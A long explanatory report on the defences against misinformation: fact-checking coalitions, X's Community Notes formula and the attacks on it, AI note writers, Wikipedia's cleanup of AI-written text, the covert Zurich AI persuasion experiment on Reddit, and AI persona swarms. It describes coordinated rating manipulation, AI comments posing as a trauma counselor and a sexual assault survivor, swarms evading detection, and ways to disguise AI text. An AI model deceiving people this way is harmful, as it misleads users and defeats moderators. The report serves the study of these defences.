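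Correcting a belief may not change how anyone votes. During the 2016 US campaign, Nyhan and colleagues tested fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). Trump's supporters became more accurate about the facts but no less favorable toward him. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of fact-checking, which most fact-checkers would say is to inform voters.

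All these experiments showed participants the fact-check, but coalitions find it hardest to get fact-checks in front of people. If only 5 percent of the people who saw a false claim also saw the correction, an effect of 0.59 points would average 0.03 across everyone who saw the claim. To reach more people, coalitions use tip lines and joint release, and #FactsFirstPH gave civic groups and churches the job of passing on fact-checks.

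There seems to be no controlled study of whether fact-checkers do better together than separately. A fair test would randomly assign similar claims to either a single newsroom or a coalition, then compare speed, errors, and the number of people reached. Without such a test, the case for coalitions rests on examples such as the pooled emails, where each organization clearly lacked something that the group had. These examples are strong evidence for sharing information about a coordinated adversary, but much weaker evidence on whether a second newsroom should review every fact-check.

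### Meta leaves, and the money shrinks

Facebook's owner, Meta, had been paying fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. It put warnings on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. This gave fact-checkers an income and a way to limit the spread of false posts, though Meta set the terms and exempted politicians' own statements. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Many of the programs it supports in other countries were still operating in mid-2026.

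A company that funds fact-checking worldwide can damage much of the field with one decision. The *2026 census* (2026) from Duke University's Reporters' Lab cites an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 fact-checkers. Three quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Nearly half had lost revenue in the past year, and over a third had cut staff.

The number of projects has fallen less than these answers might suggest. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) covered the field's annual conference in Vilnius that June. In 2025, 30 projects closed and 10 opened. By mid-2026 there were 437 in 116 countries, 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak but still more than in 2020. The count doesn't reflect staff cuts, however, since a project that drops from twelve staff to three still counts as one.

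Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, told the conference that fact-checkers have thought of themselves as a public good, which makes steady funding hard to find. The COVID-19 coalition had the same free-rider problem. Erdelyi suggested selling services that particular clients need, such as monitoring false claims for insurers or writing guides for pharmacists whose customers are misinformed. Of 20 organizations he had studied, only two or three survived on donations alone.

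Customers would make fact-checkers less dependent on one large funder, but they would also influence what gets checked. An insurer has little reason to pay fact-checkers to investigate a fake video about a candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, so election coalitions would probably still need donors or public money.

Fact-checkers face harassment and government pressure as well as financial pressure. Almost two thirds of those in the network's survey had experienced harassment, and about 30 percent reported interference or pressure from governments, according to Reporters' Lab. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, left the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over her reporting.

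### The charge of bias

When Meta ended its US fact-checking program, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, responded to this kind of criticism in Vilnius. She said that fact-checkers had been accused of bias even when they "made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan", and that fact-checking was neither censorship nor a partisan cause.

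Both sides of the dispute over whether Meta's fact-checking program was censorship have a point. Fact-checkers could not remove a post, and Meta decided what to do with their ratings. But the fact-checkers knew that a "false" rating would reduce a post's audience, so a mistaken rating meant that fewer people saw a post for no good reason.

Bias is easier to test for in fact-checkers' verdicts than in their choice of what to check. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) compared two American organizations, Snopes and PolitiFact, and found one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both had checked, after allowing for small differences in their rating scales. This suggests the verdicts are probably not arbitrary, although two organizations with the same leanings could agree and both be wrong. Their agreement also doesn't show that they choose claims fairly. A fact-checker might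 rate more of one party's statements false because that party makes more false statements or because the fact-checker looks harder at that party. Separating these explanations would require a random sample of politicians' statements, but fact-checkers usually pick the ones that seem important or doubtful.

Attacks on fact-checkers are weak evidence that their work is effective, because people also attack work that is ineffective or unfair. Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation, relied on this evidence when she told the conference that liars attack fact-checkers "precisely because what we are doing is working". Experiments provide stronger evidence. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 percent on average and sharing by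 25 percent. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 13 and 17 percent.

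## Community Notes: crowd fact-checking by algorithm

Martel and Rand tested labels from professional fact-checkers, but on the social network X, volunteers do the checking. They write Community Notes, which are short corrections with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. A formula then determines which notes the public sees. The volunteers work under aliases, so some may be partisans, paid manipulators or automated accounts. The formula protects against them mainly by favoring notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

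X, then called Twitter, started the program in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Joining requires an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). New members can only rate notes at first, and can write them once their ratings have proved reliable.

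Volunteers make the judgments, but X owns the system, admits the volunteers, sets the formula and can change or close the program. X also publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun and test the formula.

### How the formula finds agreement

Under a simple majority vote, the larger or better organized side would win. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how X's formula avoids this. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as a sum:

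predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall average.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, meaning how generously they rate notes in general.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, after the formula has accounted for everything else.
- f_u · f_n is the agreement that viewpoint explains. It is positive when the rater's viewpoint (f_u) matches the note's (f_n), and negative when they clash.

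The algorithm searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones, with a penalty for extreme values. Two people who repeatedly disagree about the same notes get viewpoints with opposite signs. The main division usually turns out to be political, even though nobody labels raters by their politics.

X shows a note if i_n is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that f_n must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes very one-sided notes.

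Suppose 100 people of average leniency (i_u = 0) rate each of two notes. Raters on one half of the political spectrum have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the other half have +1, and μ is 0.17, close to its real value.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 | 80, all "helpful" | 20 "helpful", 30 "somewhat helpful" |
| Raters at +1 | 20, all "not helpful" | 20 "helpful", 30 "somewhat helpful" |
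| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Halfway between the two sides' averages | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| i_n (the halfway value minus 0.17) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher average but fails because the formula in effect estimates how a rater in the middle would rate it. Another thousand "helpful" ratings from the side that loves it would barely change that estimate. The example leaves out the penalty for extreme values, which would lower both scores slightly without changing either result. The penalty matters more for notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

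The formula measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. If Note A were true but one side rejected it, it would get the same score as propaganda.

### How many notes appear, and when

Most notes never reach the public. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9 percent had "helpful" status and 4 percent had "not helpful" status. The other 88.1 percent were still waiting for more ratings or for agreement. X displayed a note on 13.55 percent of the posts that had at least one proposed note.

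Estimates of the delay vary. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for notes up to January 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute covering September 2025 to March 2026, found a median of about six hours for a note to get any verdict, including "not helpful". The system may have become faster, but the difference may also come from how the delay was measured, since a few very late notes can raise an average without affecting the median.

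Notes that do appear seem to work well. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program at X, summarizes the research. Allen and colleagues found 97 percent of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, though notes on subjects with fewer official sources may be less accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the posts' authors would delete them.

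The later a note appears, the fewer reposts it can prevent. Suppose a post gets half its reposts in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. A note that reduces the reposts after it by 46 percent would prevent 41 percent of all the post's reposts if it appeared after one hour, 23 percent after six hours, and about 2 percent after 26 hours.

Limited coverage reduces the effect further. If all posts with a proposed note spread equally, and notes appeared on 13.55 percent of them after six hours, the notes would prevent about 3 percent of the reposts. This may explain why an earlier paper by Chuai and colleagues found that introducing Community Notes had not reduced engagement with misinformation across the site.

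In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, said the site would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). If the messages go to people who saw a post before its note appeared, they could partly make up for the delay.

### When the two sides won't agree

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 ballots and that the conservative candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of them. One post got 4.6 million views. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its counts. Dozens of people wrote notes explaining this, but DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. Professional fact-checkers, who didn't need such agreement,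 published quickly.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analyzed 1.9 million notes and data on political divisions in 13 countries. They argue that Community Notes has a general weakness, because the requirement that stops one party from using notes against the other also lets either party's supporters block a correction. This makes the system a poor fit for elections, where the most important false claims often divide people by party.

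### What it takes to tip a note

Using a simulation with real data, Selvam and colleagues estimated how many coordinated ratings it would take to push an undeserving note over the threshold. Of the notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7 percent would have needed fewer than ten more to cross it. For all notes below the threshold, including near misses, the share was up to 31.6 percent. None of the notes that the system already scored as clearly unhelpful could be promoted with so few.

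The entry requirements make each rating more expensive for an attacker, though they don't change the number needed. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for verified phone numbers at $3 a month each. The six-month rule also prevents an attacker from creating accounts in response to a particular post, but it wouldn't stop someone who used stolen accounts, as TeamPCP did on GitHub.

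X, which employs four of the paper's seven authors, had already introduced another defense when the paper was published. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on everyone's ratings, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked one eligible account in 100, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, at roughly $3,000 per note. A government could easily afford that, but X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and 1,000 accounts would be harder to hide than ten.

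Hiding a whole category of notes takes far more accounts. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 20 percent of the raters always marked down good notes with a particular political slant, none of those notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. In a polarized population, as few as 5 percent of raters could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes. X's filter discards ratings from people who often disagree with the final verdicts, but it fails once there are enough bad raters to change those verdicts.

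About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, so 5 percent would be 65,000. An attacker might need fewer, because some raters have much more influence than others. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20 percent of raters provide 80 percent of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most politically one-sided. When they reran the formula without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3 percent) disappeared. They also tried removing 10,000 raters, which they describe as about 0.007 percent of the total, but 10,000 is nearly 0.8 percent of 1.3 million. The system is still sensitive to a small group, but less so than their percentage suggests.

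Many helpful notes stay hidden even when all the raters are honest. In Truong and colleagues' baseline, which had no bad raters or polarization, 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes never appeared. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, only 1.3 percent never appeared. Much of the problem therefore seems to be a shortage of ratings, just as help desks and maintainers have more reports than they can check.

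There is some evidence of manipulation on the real site. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Conservative politicians, including the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They rated 97 percent of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful, and an unusually high share of the notes disappeared. Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were correct.

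Other attempts to influence ratings happen openly. Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had become public about three hours after somebody proposed it, and it lost that status roughly a day after the appeal. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. They can't prove that the appeals caused the note to disappear, since a displayed note attracts many new ratings anyway.

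### AI note writers

Since September 2, 2025, X has let people connect AI programs that propose notes. A new program must first submit 50 test notes, which X checks automatically for broken links, abuse and opinion. It can then publish about ten notes a day, or up to 500 if raters approve of enough of them. Like PyPI's extra weight for trusted reporters, the quota gives more influence to accounts with a good record, and it keeps the programs from flooding the raters, who are still supposed to be human. X offers no public interface for submitting ratings automatically, but a verified phone number doesn't prove that a rater is human.

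The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent. Indicator described them at the time as anonymous bots and attributed their influence to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

In *Briefing*, written with two Indicator journalists, DiResta (2026) reported in October that six accounts belonging to X produced over 90 percent of AI-written notes in September and 55 percent of all notes X displayed. The six accounts run on a program called Community Writer. It collects posts that users have asked about, predicts which could earn a public note, and has AI models research and draft one. Other models reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every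 minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. In June 2026, the program drafted notes for about 240,000 posts and submitted about 40,000 notes, and X displayed about 3,600 of them.

Studies disagree on whether people rate AI notes higher than human ones:

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: all writers, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
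| Li and Bakker: one AI writer and a set of human notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| DiResta: X's six accounts, counting deleted notes | about 9% | not given |

Li and Bakker warn in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that their AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings. It still had a higher success rate than 84.7 percent of individual human writers, so the human notes in their comparison were probably better than usual. DiResta's lower figure is for a later period, when X's program was writing notes on posts where there was much less demand for them.

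The studies agree more about how many ratings AI notes need. The R Street Institute calculated that raters gave 304 ratings for every AI note displayed, compared with 908 for every human one. Miller and colleagues likewise report that Community Writer produced 52 percent of displayed notes in June while using 22 percent of the ratings. Needing fewer ratings may be AI's biggest contribution, because ratings are the system's scarcest resource. AI notes aren't much faster, though, with R Street finding a median time to verdict of 6.0 hours, compared with 6.3 for human notes.

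### Are the volunteers leaving?

Miller and colleagues consider AI and human writers complementary. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones. The researchers infer that people saw the AI notes and felt no need to write their own. But the same pattern could also mean that AI is crowding out volunteers, who stop writing because a bot has usually proposed a note first. When Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time.

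According to X's figures, the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent between early September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. For every 100 notes displayed daily at the start, there were 186 a year later, and X's six accounts wrote 55 percent of those, or about 102. People wrote at most the other 84, so the number of human notes displayed each day fell by at least roughly 16 percent.

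AI may have replaced note writers who were already leaving, rather than causing the fall in their number. Indicator counted 30,000 to 40,000 people writing notes each month in 2024, and the number mostly declined in 2025. Truong and colleagues cite evidence that 63 percent of new writers in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44 percent in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are more likely to quit. X could test whether AI caused the fall by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many people wrote their own.

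Losing human writers would matter because AI programs can't easily investigate events that have just happened. DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official had already published. Reading officials' posts on X would have cost money.

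X's engineers say their note-writing program uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as everyone else's. DiResta replies that X doesn't have to pay for its own models and data, and few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. Community Notes began as a way to move fact-checking decisions from the company to its users, but X now chooses the formula that selects notes and writes most of the notes selected. Human raters can still reject anything X's program writes.

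Raters also influence what the program writes. X trained one of the program's models on past ratings, and the program discards drafts that it predicts raters will reject. This saves raters time, but it could also cause the program to discard accurate notes on divisive subjects, where the formula already works poorly.

### Copies on other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. Meta's covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In its first few months, about 70,000 people wrote 15,000 notes, and Meta published around 6 percent of them. TikTok had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Indicator points out that Meta and TikTok are less open with their data than X. Outsiders therefore can't test either system for manipulation as they have tested X's.

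The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta dropped its fact-checkers there. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed the notes that appeared. It found that some corrected politicians, whose statements the old program had exempted, while others weren't fact-checks.

Volunteers may also find it harder to write good notes as professional fact-checkers disappear. Borenstein and colleagues, in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), studied the sources that notes on X cite. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, notes were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers when they dealt with already documented misleading claims. If a platform stops paying fact-checkers, its volunteers can still draw on their work, but only while someone else pays for it.

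## Wikipedia and Reddit: volunteer moderators against machine-written text

X knows which of its note writers are AI programs because they join through a separate process. On Wikipedia and Reddit, people who post machine-written text often don't say so, and the volunteers who maintain the sites have to detect it themselves. Wikipedia's editors have organized a defense that relies mainly on checking sources. The moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, did not notice an AI experiment that ran there for four months.

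### How Wikipedia's editors organized

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles and settle its rules in public discussions, without an editor-in-chief. Some of them, called administrators, can delete pages and block accounts. In 2023 a few editors formed a working group, WikiProject AI Cleanup, after noticing what one of them called "unnatural writing", according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

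Wikipedia editors keep a public list of signs of machine-written text. It includes stock phrases such as "stands as a testament", promotional words like "breathtaking", and formatting codes that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't. Some signs also suggest when the text was added. For example, text that overuses "delve" was probably added in 2023 or early 2024.

In August 2025 Wikipedia editors agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written pages without the usual week of discussion. Two kinds of evidence qualify a page for this, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. One is a leftover remark from a chatbot to its user, such as "Up to my last training update". The other is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the subject.

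That November, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with a broader ban because reports about AI text were overwhelming them, according to an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using AI to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still use it to suggest refinements to their own writing and, under separate rules, to translate articles from other languages.

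These rules apply only to the English edition. German editors had voted 208 to 108 in February for a wider ban that also covers discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The Chinese edition has a similar cleanup project, but parts of it are still placeholders, according to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026).

### From a suspicious phrase to a deleted page

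Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, and the newer practices that 林 describes give roughly this procedure:

1. An editor searches Wikipedia for several telltale phrases at once, or follows up an edit that an automatic filter has logged.
2. The editor finds out when somebody added the text. If that was before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, AI almost certainly didn't write it. The guide notes that this happens "startlingly often".
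3. The editor opens the cited sources to see whether they exist and support the text.
4. The editor looks through the author's other recent contributions and asks the author about them.
5. The editor removes any invented reference along with the claim attached to it, then corrects or cuts the rest. A public noticeboard takes cases that are too large for one person.
6. If the whole page is machine-written and meets the 2025 rule, an administrator can delete it at once. Other pages go through slower procedures.

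Someone who has added machine-written text to one article has often added it to many. If an editor had changed 200 articles and each took 20 minutes to check, the cleanup would take about 67 hours. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content therefore lets volunteers undo such an editor's contributions without reviewing each one. They must link to a discussion that justifies the removal, and the contributions must match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Pages that only this editor worked on can be deleted after five days if nobody objects.

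Anyone may restore the text, but they have to check it and its sources first. This leaves the checking to whoever wants to keep the text, so nobody has to spend time on passages that no one misses. The removal is easy to undo, like PyPI's quarantine of a suspicious package. But some accurate text will disappear because nobody cared enough to check it.

### Why a false reference is better evidence than style

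According to research cited in the cleanup guide, people who use AI models a lot can tell whether an article is AI-generated about 90 percent of the time, while people who seldom use them do little better than chance. The best commercial detectors are right more than 95 percent of the time. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor.

That conclusion holds only if about half the pages the expert looks at are machine-written. If AI wrote fewer of them, more of the accusations will be false. The table assumes that the reader or detector is equally accurate on human and AI text:

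| Share of pages that AI wrote | False accusations, 90% accuracy | False accusations, 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 5% | 68% | 50% |

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and found significant AI-generated content in up to 5 percent. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles created in its programs since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent, for AI text (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*).

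Both figures may be out of date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Pangram seems to make few false accusations. It flagged no student work from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If it checked 500 articles from before then, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Even when a flag is correct, the student may not have added the text. One instructor found that some of the flagged text was already in the Wikipedia articles the students were editing.

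Searching for telltale phrases first helps because a much larger share of the pages found this way will be machine-written. Even so, Wikipedia doesn't accept a high detector score as grounds for speedy deletion, and it requires more than stylistic evidence before punishing an editor.

Checking for invented references avoids most of this uncertainty. An editor can look for the book, and if it doesn't exist, the citation breaks Wikipedia's rules no matter who wrote it. Invented references are also harder to disguise than telltale wording. Anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid "breathtaking", and Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) used Wikipedia's public list of signs of AI writing as a source of tips. The list warns against merely removing the signs, because that could make detection harder. But a secret list would be of little use to a project that depends on thousands of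 volunteers, and someone who removes every listed sign still needs sources that support the text.

AI models have become better at finding real sources, which makes their citations slower to check. An AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works that were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Checking that a title exists takes a minute, but checking whether the work supports the claim requires someone to get hold of it and, in this case, read French. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares citations with claims, though the project's co-founder, Ellia Lebleu, says it makes mistakes too.

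Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a panel at which Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, said that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match each statement to its source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, had found a sourcing failure in every flagged text. Wunsch didn't report checking unflagged work as closely, and students also misread sources without AI.

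Even a source that supports the claim may be machine-written. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them. Checking those references at ten minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours. Judging whole sites is quicker, since each accounts for about 14 references on average, and editors can blocklist the worst.

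### Four months on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum had 3.8 million users and extensive rules to keep debates civil. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 to see whether they could change people's minds. They reviewed the comments before posting them and used "dozens of accounts", according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

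404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the experiment produced more than a thousand comments. Their supposed authors included a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man who disagreed with the Black Lives Matter movement.

The moderators learned of the study when the researchers wrote to them as "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). The moderators told the forum on April 26, 2025.

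The AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The university said it would not publish the results, so the figure never went through peer review. A comparison with ordinary commenters would also favor the AI, because many people write a line or two with little effort. Some of the comments may have persuaded readers through an invented life story rather than through their arguments.

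The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical", and the company issued legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later told 404 Media that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

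The researchers could have asked the moderators beforehand without telling ordinary users. The argument for secrecy is that people who know they are talking to an AI model may respond differently, and that hostile operators won't ask for permission. But laboratory studies had already found that AI models can shift firmly held beliefs, so secrecy was harder to justify for the question the researchers set out to answer than for testing whether anyone would notice.

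### What the moderators' silence proves

A careful operator can get a thousand machine-written comments past attentive volunteers. The researchers' operation was small and slow. If they had used, say, 36 accounts, a thousand comments over 120 days would mean that each account posted about once every four days, which is unlikely to make a moderator suspicious.

Moderators also had little to check in the comments. Unlike a Wikipedia article, a stranger's account of an assault has no references to look up, and demanding proof would be cruel to the real survivors who post there.

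None of this shows that hostile groups are using the forum in the same way. Moderators who can't detect such accounts would see the same thing whether there were none or thousands. The experiment is also weak evidence about larger campaigns, because reviewing a million comments at a minute each would take people nearly 17,000 hours, and without review more mistakes would get through. Reddit can see technical data that its volunteers can't, such as accounts' network addresses, so the moderators' failure isn't a full test of the company's defenses.

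Counts of AI text on Reddit are also inconclusive. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024, or roughly 24,500. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human posts, false alarms would make up about 40 percent of those 24,500 posts. Many of the people who did post AI text may only have wanted help with their English.

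### Swarms of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a far more automated version of what the Zurich researchers did. In such a swarm, one operator runs thousands of AI personas across several platforms with little supervision. Each persona keeps the same identity and remembers its past conversations. The personas pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content, and adjust to what gets a response.

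This variety would weaken a common method of detection. Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be a coincidence, such as posting the same text at the same times. Personas with different voices and schedules would show fewer of these similarities.

In this account, the main danger is false consensus. People often adopt opinions because many others seem to hold them, which is reasonable if the others made up their own minds. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If an operator adds 25 fake voters who all choose the wrong answer, the majority will be right only about 28 percent of the time, even though four fifths of the voters are honest.

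Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass people until they withdraw from public life, and to fill the web with text meant for AI models' training data. They suspect that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already targets training data, because its articles appear on hundreds of domains that few people visit. Exposing a swarm might not help much, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones, and anyone can then dismiss an opponent as a bot.

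Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their own example of an older campaign gives reason to doubt how much of this will happen. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labor, which AI could remove. But more posts won't necessarily reach more people, because every account still competes for readers' attention.

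The fake networks that researchers caught in 2025 and 2026 were often much cruder. Storm-1516 mostly published duplicates before Armenia's election, and TeamPCP buried the LiteLLM warning under a few recycled phrases. These cases are weak evidence that swarms are rare, because crude campaigns are the easiest to catch. The r/changemyview experiment was more like a swarm in its use of personas, but people reviewed the comments and nobody has shown that the accounts coordinated.

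A swarm might also be hard for its own operator to control. Schroeder and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, argue that groups of AI agents can develop their own norms, which may then shift suddenly and override the operator's instructions.

### Watching for swarms

Most of the proposed defenses try to make swarms more expensive to run, since nobody expects to stop them completely. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for unnatural coordination, with outside audits, and to let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. This approach judges how accounts behave, so nobody has to decide which opinions are true. But real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and operators can train their personas to imitate those movements. Operators could also use a swarm to file false reports against their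 opponents.

Researchers could prepare by testing detectors on AI agents in a simulated social network, though a detector that works there may miss real swarms that behave differently. Schroeder and colleagues also consider letting clearly labeled AI agents answer propaganda. They call this perhaps the most perilous option, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics.

Financial measures avoid some of these problems. Platforms could publish audited figures on bot traffic and refuse to pay for views from fake accounts. Otherwise they have a reason to tolerate bots, which make a site look busier to advertisers.

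The proposal most like the defenders' existing networks is an "AI Influence Observatory" that universities, nonprofits and international bodies would run jointly. Members would agree on shared standards of evidence and combine technical data with reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers. An impartial body could investigate serious cross-border cases and publish its findings, and regulators would decide whether to act.

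CheckFirst and its partners did something similar on a small scale when they pooled Operation Overload emails collected from 20 organizations. The observatory would probably be most useful against campaigns that leave traces in many places. It would have had little chance of spotting the Zurich accounts, which operated in only one forum, unless Reddit had shared data that moderators couldn't see. Verified reports also take time, so the platforms would still have to handle anything urgent.

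### Proving that an account is a person

Moderators could instead try to keep fake people out. Every test of whether an account belongs to a person also keeps out or exposes some real people:

| Test | How an impostor gets through | Cost to real people |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation over time | Ages an account patiently or steals an old one | Newcomers have to wait |
| Vouching by members | Deceives, bribes or hacks a trusted member | People without connections can't join, and the records show who knows whom |
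| Identity documents or biometrics | Steals, buys or rents an identity | People without papers can't join, and anonymous users risk exposure |
| A small fee | Pays it | Some people can't pay, and the payment may reveal their name |

Reputation is the most open of these tests and the one AI weakens most. Wikipedia's editors used to judge strangers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and Ross told the Wiki Education panel that AI breaks down those signals. Jia Tan had to earn trust in the xz project slowly, but an AI model could earn trust for hundreds of personas at once. An attacker can also skip the wait by stealing old accounts, as TeamPCP apparently did.

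Vouching works well in small networks where people know one another, such as FIRST and Access Now's trusted contacts. A forum with millions of members can't easily rely on it. A government could also use a list of who vouched for whom to find a dissident's friends.

Identity checks scale better, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, biometric data creates privacy risks, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. They add that requiring real names would endanger activists and whistleblowers who depend on anonymity.

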